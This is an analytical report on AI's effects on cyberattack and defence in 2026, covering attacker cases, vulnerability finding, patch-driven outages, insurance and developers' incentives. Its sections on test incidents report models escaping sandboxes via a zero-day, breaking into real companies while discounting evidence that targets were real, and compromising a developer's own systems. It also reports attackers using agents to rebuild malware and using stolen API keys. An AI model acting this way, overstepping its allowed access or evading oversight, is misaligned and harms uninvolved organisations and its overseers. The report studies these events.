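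A steady lag in months can still mean a growing gap in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open models can. If progress has sped up since then, the same lag means a bigger gap. The blog post on K3 similarly says that fewer months separate open and closed models than before, but that "the months are denser now".

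Careful vetting keeps some attackers out while open-weight models catch up, but any delay in giving defenders access shortens their head start. If open-weight models are five months behind and a hospital's security team waits two months for approval, the team has three months to find and repair its vulnerabilities before attackers can download a similar model.

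## What attackers and defenders have gained so far

In the best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026, attackers used Claude models that anyone could pay for, and some used stolen access. They did not have to wait for a strong open-weight model. Over the same period, defenders used restricted models to find thousands of software flaws. Models being tested also broke into several organisations without any attacker telling them to.

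### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI agents carried out much of the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this practice had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The table shows four of the 2026 report's cases, from December 2025 to August 2026.

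| Attackers | Targets | What they took | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products detected it |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company; citizens' records from a government agency | Searched for zero-days around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month |
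| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Companies in many industries, including an airline and an energy company | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, with millions of payment card records | Did nearly all the work in one large theft |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, of which the activist got into at least 14 | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped to build the tools |

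The attackers in all these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. This is some evidence that the safeguards on those models work, though Anthropic may not have detected every attack.

The Russian case is a clear example of spillover from coding products. The group ran its deceptive emails through Claude Code, and its operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agent's instructions.

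Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical. It also sees only what people do with Claude, so it misses attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. A source outside Anthropic, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026), mentions an attack on US water systems in which the attackers' program appeared to be AI-generated.

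#### How much of this is due to AI

Anthropic can tell from its records that an agent did the work, but it is much harder to tell whether the attack would have happened without one. The company tries to judge how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, based on speed, scale and depth. These judgments are informed opinions, because the company has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI.

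The activist's campaign is the strongest evidence of a large effect. Working alone, the activist attacked dozens of organisations and built a searchable database of tens of millions of rows to expose people linked to a political movement. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier.

ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so AI probably sped up its affiliates' attacks more than it enabled them. One affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic links the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group that would presumably have spied on Ukraine without AI.

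Attackers mostly used old methods, such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, with AI to do the work at low cost. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. There seems to be no public estimate of the share of global cybercrime losses due to AI.

#### What an attempt costs

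Attackers who want money can ignore any target that costs more to attack than it is likely to bring in. The smallest haul worth pursuing is

cost of an attempt ÷ chance that it succeeds

Suppose an attempt takes a specialist 20 hours at $100 an hour and succeeds 2 per cent of the time. For the attacker to break even, a target has to be worth at least $2,000 ÷ 0.02 = $100,000. If an agent can make the same attempt for $50, the minimum drops to $2,500, and targets as small as a dental practice become worth attacking.

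A company with 50 employees used to be fairly safe from expert attackers because there were few of them and they had richer targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this attacker scarcity and argues that security teams can no longer rely on it, but gives no estimate in dollars.

The nearest public figure for the cost of an attack comes from the AI Security Institute's tests, where a successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same and 3 in 10 runs succeed, as on one of the institute's test ranges, each success costs about $140. That covers only computing, which is now cheap. The total cost of an attack is still unknown, because the range had no human defenders and real attackers must also find a way in, hide their identity and turn what they steal into money.

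Some attackers do not pay for the computing they use. Anthropic reports that the activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to an AI model. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owners of the stolen keys got the bill, and the attacks appeared to come from them.

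#### The time between a repair and an attack

When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using language models and agents for this work. Anthropic also describes criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws, but its report has no figures on how much faster they have become.

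Even a moderate change would matter. Suppose attackers need 20 days to work out a flaw from its patch, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If agents cut the attackers' time to 2 days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, even though it patches as quickly as before. It would have to install the patch within 12 days to bring its exposure back down to 10.

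The industry's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities date from a time when attackers took longer to develop exploits. People who find a vulnerability usually wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after the patch if one comes out sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but it protects them less if an attacker with a good AI agent can work out an exploit from the patch alone.

### What defenders have found

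Defenders were finding more flaws before Anthropic announced its first restricted model. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, began in April.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first weeks, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

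Anthropic also had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the results looked like this:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

Of the flaws that people checked, 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated, which is a good record for an automatic tool. But maintainers had patched only 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them.

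The security expert Bruce Schneier questioned these figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), objecting that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic says it withholds details because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. On patching, it says that many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days and that some repair flaws without announcing it. Both explanations are reasonable, but outsiders still cannot check most of the ten thousand vulnerabilities.

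Anthropic says that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure can include only bugs that have already been patched, and in the first weeks of a project those are the ones that were quick to patch.

#### The maintainers' share

Volunteers write and maintain much of the software that Anthropic scanned. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and several told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

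Companies that fix their own code have done so much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that finds flaws and proposes fixes, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. So AI can speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them, at least where the code's owner has paid staff to check the fixes.

In October, Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, according to *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026). Some of them led to repairs in OpenSSH, which administrators around the world use to log in to servers. The projects averaged about 20 issues each. If each issue takes three hours to check and repair, a volunteer with two spare hours a week would need 30 weeks to get through one project's issues.

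#### How a backlog grows

Suppose a team receives 10 reports of flaws a week and repairs 10. AI then raises reports to 40 a week and helps the team repair 15. The team is working faster than before, but its backlog grows by 25 a week and reaches 300 after 12 weeks. At 15 repairs a week, a flaw reported then will wait 20 weeks for repair.

That wait is longer than the 90 days, or about 13 weeks, that finders usually allow before they publish a flaw. The backlog reaches 13 × 15 = 195 reports in the eighth week, and from then on each new report waits more than 13 weeks. If the finders keep to the 90-day rule, they will publish every later flaw before the team has repaired it.

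The team can avoid much of the danger by fixing serious flaws first. If 10 of the 40 weekly reports are serious, it can fix all 10 and five others. Reliable severity ratings may therefore help a maintainer more than a longer list of bugs.

A repair also has to reach the people who use the software. Until they install it, they may be worse off, because the patch gives attackers a new clue about the flaw. Finding a thousand flaws does not by itself make anyone safer, and the list is valuable to anyone who steals it.

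### The outages of November 2026

Faster patching also has a downside. Between November 13 and 17, 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft's email and office software, payments at JPMorgan Chase, several Apple services and a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA). A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence of one.

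Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, directly linked one outage, at the NSA, to AI. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many of the world's websites, and administrators had been installing urgent patches since October. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Clayton said some systems did not come back up after patching and that the same had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

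The link to the other outages is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks had also linked their problems to flaws found by AI, but JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI agents were not the cause. The FAA outage had nothing to do with AI. Workers were replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable, and the new connection flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

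Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. His colleague Arun Sundararajan found the official account plausible because AI has made detection much better but has not sped up correction to match.

More patches will cause more outages even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose 1 patch in 200 breaks something. A company that installs 20 a month can expect a failure every ten months, but if it installs 100 a month, it can expect one every two months. An increase of this size is realistic, since one release in the spring from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual. A company could reduce failures by testing patches for longer, but attackers would then have more time to exploit the unpatched flaws.

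### Proving that code has no flaws

Patching removes flaws one at a time, while formal verification is meant to rule out a whole class of them by proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input.

Ordinary tests can't do this because there are too many inputs. If an input is ten characters long and each character has 256 possible values, there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 38 million years. A proof covers all of them at once, for example by showing that the program always checks the length of its input before it copies anything.

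Proving security properties of software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved such properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned these tests into mathematical statements, and Claude proved that the tested code would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

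The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. No person could review that much text, but a small program called a proof checker can go through every step and reject any proof that contains a mistake. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, since it doesn't matter if a model sometimes produces nonsense. Writing proofs is a checkable task, like repairing code that has tests.

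A proof may fail because the statement is false and the program has a bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

The guarantees are narrow, covering 239 entry points, or about two per library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Proving that a program never crashes doesn't rule out other flaws, such as showing one customer another's orders. The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a chip design far less common than x86, which most servers use. Work on x86 has begun, and Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an x86 program on Linux.

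Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes it cheap to prove code correct, security may no longer depend on patching each new flaw before attackers exploit it. Galois works in formal verification and would profit from this, but the argument is sound for flaws in code. It does not apply to stolen passwords, which many of the attackers in Anthropic's report used to get in, because even a correct program will admit someone with a valid password.

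### Break-ins by models under test

Some of the harm in 2026 came from developers' own tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to escape an isolated test environment and then entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI paused some training afterwards.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six in which it had broken into a real organisation. These six runs made up three incidents, all in exercises set up with Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

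| Model | Harm | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of its live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems; took a security company's credentials and used them to go further | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
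| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. But the incidents show how weak ordinary defences can be. Claude broke in using only basic methods, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

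Anthropic first concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in an exercise. In September, it instead judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. METR has agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks.

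The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Anthropic had used AI agents for the first search, so the missed case is a reason to be cautious about relying on them to find such behaviour.

Other testers had similar problems. On August 4, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken several unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered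 real companies' systems.

The known damage from Anthropic's incidents is much smaller than what criminals stole with Claude. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the actions in those incidents. But the damage is still an externality, because the victims had no part in the tests and got nothing from them.

### Which side gains

Irregular thinks the same improvement in AI helps attackers more, because they can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders must protect every system. Suppose a company has 100 systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If AI helps the company cut the risk to 0.1 per cent on every system, that chance falls to under 10 per cent. If the improvement reaches only half of the systems, the chance is still 42 per cent.

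Attackers can also use a new tool at once and don't care if their software breaks something, while defenders have to test, schedule and install each repair. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

Defenders also have advantages, because they can search their code before they release it, and each flaw they repair is gone for every attacker. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, of which defenders with the best model find 80 and attackers with a weaker one find 20. If the two searches are independent, defenders also find about 16 of the attackers' 20. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers have about 4 flaws left. But if defenders repair only 14 per cent, the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by May, attackers still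 have about 18.

In the long run, automation favours defenders of maintained software. A program has a limited number of flaws, and better searches and proofs should let defenders remove them faster than attackers can exploit them. Anthropic expects developers to catch most bugs before release and hacking to become much less common. But that depends on new code having fewer flaws than old code, and coding agents are producing a lot of new code. Old equipment that nobody updates will remain vulnerable, and so will people who can be tricked into giving away a password.

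So far, attackers have probably gained more against small and poorly defended organisations, while companies like Mozilla and Cloudflare are probably safer than they were. Defenders' gains may be larger than they look, because a stolen database is easy to count, while an attack that failed because the flaw had been fixed leaves almost no trace.

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies and other organisations published an open letter warning that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services signed it, and so did Google, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Sabin reports that the signatories thought organisations had only months to prepare before cheap AI exposed hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services to far more attacks.

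The letter asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and to expect better security from what it buys, including AI-generated code. It asks technology companies to make AI defences that operators of essential services can use, and governments to share threat intelligence and pay for defence. It also asks frontier developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money, training and practical help, though the signers committed no funds of their own.

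Many of the signers sell security products or the models that create the danger, so they have a stake in the warning. But their timing was about right. Ten weeks later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivalled Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests. Organisations that had started work in August would by then have had less time than the industry normally allows for fixing a single flaw.

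## Whether the market rewards developers for security

Companies look after security best when they have to pay for their own failures. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives the example of cash-machine fraud. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud and even spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

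Anderson expected trouble wherever the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. In another example, which he borrowed from the economist Hal Varian, computer owners might pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but few would pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, guarding a model against theft protects the AI developer's own business, while stopping a customer from using the model to rob a hospital mostly protects the hospital.

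Rushing a product to market can also be rational. In many software markets, the company that wins users first tends to keep them, because other firms build products around its own and switching becomes expensive. Anderson thought this explained both the so-called Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and why early platforms had so little security, since access controls made work harder for the programmers that platform companies needed to attract. Safeguards that interrupt a coding agent annoy programmers in the same way. But AI developers have a weaker hold on their customers, because a buyer can quickly try a rival's agent on the same bugs.

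### What a safeguard costs and whom it protects

A developer that thinks only of its own profit will add a safeguard if

share of the harm it bears × harm prevented > revenue lost

Society as a whole gains from the safeguard if

harm prevented > revenue lost

The two tests are guaranteed to agree only if the developer bears all the harm. In the hypothetical example below, it bears 10 per cent, through lost customers, legal costs and damage to its own systems. The figures are in millions of dollars a year, and "expected harm" is the average cost of attacks that use the developer's model, including the cost to the developer itself and to everyone else.

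| Safeguards | Revenue lost | Expected harm | Cost to the developer | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 30 | 500 | 80 | 530 |
| Refusals and account checks | 100 | 200 | 120 | 300 |
| Manual approval of all security work | 300 | 50 | 305 | 350 |

Refusals combined with account checks would be best for society as a whole, but the developer does best with refusals alone because the checks would cost it another $40 million. The checks would save outsiders $270 million. Requiring manual approval would be too strict even for society as a whole, because it would give up $200 million of revenue to prevent $150 million of harm.

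Account checks cost the developer another $70 million in revenue and prevent another $300 million of harm. The developer would therefore add them if it bore more than 70/300, or about 23 per cent, of that harm.

Competition weakens a developer's incentive to introduce the checks alone. If $50 million of the $70 million goes to rivals, the developer still loses it, although society does not. If half of the attackers also move to rivals, the checks prevent only $150 million of harm, and the developer would have to bear about 47 per cent of that harm for the checks to be worth their cost. But if all developers introduce the same checks, customers have no reason to leave. The checks then cost this developer $20 million and prevent the full $300 million of harm, so they are worth their cost even if the developer bears only 10 per cent of that harm.

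The example only roughly estimates the cost to society, since customers may value a service at more than they pay for it and the developer saves the expense of providing it. Still, it gives a way to judge the forces that might make developers more careful. To work, each must raise the developer's share of the harm or lower the price of the safeguard.

### A reputation that rivals can damage

Reputation raises the share, because customers may leave after an attack even if no court makes the developer pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, and so hurt its business even if its own models had done no harm. The prospectus gives 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's gave them 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors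 include possible harms from runaway AI*.

Anthropic therefore has a reason to want careful rivals, but less reason to be more careful than they are. If an incident costs five equal developers $10 billion in business and customers blame them equally, the one responsible loses $2 billion and the other four together lose $8 billion. Anderson compares such problems to a village common, where a peasant who adds a sheep gets nearly all the benefit while the neighbours share the damage to the grass. A careful developer can avoid sharing the blame only if customers can tell it apart from the others.

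Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus lists what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering that harm. He has a stake in the idea, because he runs a register of AI harms that would supply some of the contents. But he is right that a prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to them, and Anthropic's covers roughly the share of harm that was 10 per cent in the example.

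Some of the harm would fall on Anthropic itself. Claude writes most of the company's code and does a growing part of its safety research, and Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. Developers have their own reasons to take that danger seriously, but they need outside pressure to worry as much about harm to others, such as a hospital they have no connection to.

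Investors may push developers toward stronger security or away from it. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* tells them to watch for incidents that could damage business customers' trust, and also for whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic admits its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that these models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

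Anthropic has some protection from impatient shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the trust cannot stop customers from leaving or reduce the company's computing bills. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead.

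Investors read the warnings and bought more than $81 billion of shares. They might have paid more for a safer company, but nobody can observe what they would have paid.

### Selling defence

Developers can also earn money from security directly. In its prospectus, Anthropic names cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity and describes its product Claude Security. OpenAI has a partner programme that lets approved security companies use its cyber models in their own products and in work for clients, but the clients get no direct access to the models. EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026) cites The Economist's report that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, expects security to become a "huge business" for the company within two years.

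Companies that bear their own losses from theft have good reason to buy security tools. In late October, thieves took more than $6 billion in virtual assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which said it would absorb the loss instead of passing it to users. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, and Binance has not connected it to AI in its disclosures. An exchange facing losses that large would pay a great deal for a tool that might prevent them.

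This business rewards developers for building models that find flaws and for being suppliers that security teams trust. Both help defenders. But attackers also want models that find flaws, as Anthropic acknowledges in the filing, and the money comes from organisations that can afford protection.

If stronger models make attacks more common, companies will also buy more protection, some of it from the developers of those models. In the example above, suppose each $100 million of harm leads companies to buy defences that earn the developer $5 million in profit. The developer's effective share of the harm then drops from 10 to 5 per cent, and even refusals no longer pay, because they cost $30 million and save the developer only $25 million. There is no evidence that any developer has made a model more dangerous to sell protection. The weaker risk is that security sales offset part of a developer's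 losses from attacks and make prevention less urgent.

Selling defence can also push work onto other people. Anthropic offers participating open-source projects a free scanner that sends maintainers its findings without anyone checking them first. Anthropic warns that some findings may be wrong, so maintainers have to spend time checking them.

### Paying for software that everyone uses

Much of the software most in need of repair is free and has no owner who would buy Claude Security. If repairing a library costs $1 million and saves 100 companies $50,000 each, the total savings are $5 million, but no single company would pay for the whole repair. If all 100 split the cost, each would pay $10,000 to save $50,000, but each would do better still if the other 99 paid.

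Some of the money for this work came from Project Glasswing. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, on top of up to $100 million in usage credits. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

The credits are valued at the price charged to customers. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so $100 million would buy four trillion tokens of reading or 800 billion of writing. Providing this presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, but the company was short of computing power that year and could have sold some of the capacity.

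The $4 million in cash was a little over an hour's revenue for Anthropic, which took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. It would pay 27 programmers $150,000 each for a year. Anthropic gave 25 times as much in credits, although maintainers needed people to check and repair flaws more than they needed reports. Partners can also use the model to write repairs, so the imbalance is less bad than it looks.

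Anthropic also had business reasons to be generous. Its partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, which all supply it with computing power or chips. A partner that builds its security checks around Mythos may keep paying for it after the credits run out. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the limited release had elements of a publicity stunt, and argues that Anthropic had little to lose by holding the model back while it was ahead of its competitors. The repairs are still useful, but this suggests that such spending is easiest for a company in the lead.

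The signers of the August 2026 open letter on cyber defence reportedly pledged no money of their own, as one would expect from the example of the 100 companies.

### What customers can see

Customers could reward safe developers by choosing them, but they can't easily tell which ones are safe. Anderson illustrates this problem with a market of 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on safeguards will struggle to charge more for them if buyers can't judge them.

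Independent testing can help, but it matters who pays for it. Under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, sellers of security products paid for their own evaluations. Anderson found that this encouraged them to shop around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. The scheme did not work satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases in which he was involved.

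The evidence on what AI customers value is thin, and most of it points to priorities other than security. Ortutay reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, so it evidently believes that some of them care about it. But business customers have mostly complained about prices and refusals. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* described OpenAI's model as better at coding, cheaper per task and "less monitorable", meaning that its reasoning is harder to check, and called its release OpenAI's biggest launch of a language model. The launch announcement had 36 million views within nine hours. Views don't measure sales, but they suggest that the harder-to-check reasoning did not put people off.

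The US government, a very large customer, punished a developer for restricting how its technology could be used. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute is about permitted uses, not software security, but a developer that lost customers over security restrictions would bear the loss in the same way.

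### Why insurers have not filled the gap

An insurer that covers losses from cyberattacks can charge careless companies more than careful ones, as car insurers do with drivers. If AI has made attacks more likely, cyber insurance should cost more.

Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reported in October that cyber insurance prices were still falling despite repeated warnings about Mythos from Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan. Insurers may disagree with him. In June, one insurer's chief executive, Jim Williamson, said that the media tend to exaggerate such threats and that defenders have more of the advantages, according to Sclafane (2026), in *Mythos Myths*. Falling prices are some evidence for Williamson's view, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they are not strong evidence, because insurers competing for customers can keep prices too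 low until the claims arrive.

Some insurers exclude losses caused by AI, but most have not stated a position. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND found this by studying insurers' official filings, lawsuits and records of AI incidents, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings*. A company whose policy does not mention AI may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

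Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to help insurers price AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers would gain little by giving discounts to companies with those controls.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by the AI insurance company AIUC, estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for them. The study also warns that customers could all suffer losses at once because so many of them depend on a few model providers. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the study's co-authors.

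An insurer is more likely to face a very large loss if its customers all depend on the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the hospitals depend on one model and a single fault would hit every one of them, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion in one year. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

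AIUC thinks cover worth billions is possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but it sells such insurance and so has reason to be hopeful. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help the market grow.

Even well-priced cyber insurance would mostly put pressure on the organizations that buy it rather than on AI developers. A hospital that pays a higher premium has a reason to install its patches faster. The developer of the model that attackers use pays nothing unless the law makes it liable.

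### What OpenAI's pause cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed its AI development for the sake of safety. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, it discovered that agents had compromised its own research systems. On July 20 it shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

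OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing a job uses, so monitoring a $1 million job costs roughly another $200,000. The monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If a possible breach is critical, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the work.

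This takes money and time, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders. But OpenAI was also protecting itself. The agents had damaged its infrastructure and reputation, so it bore far more of the harm than it would if a customer used its models to steal from a hospital. The pause is good evidence that a developer will slow down for a danger inside its own systems, but weaker evidence that it would slow down to protect outsiders.

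The pause seems to have cost OpenAI little commercially. Astra came out on September 3 and drew more attention than any other recent OpenAI launch, although the company may have lost sales in the preceding weeks. It is unclear whether the pause was long enough. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem had apparently been more widespread than they first thought. Shipper was describing other people's concerns, and Axios also cautioned that a temporary pause might not be enough.

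### Where the computing power went

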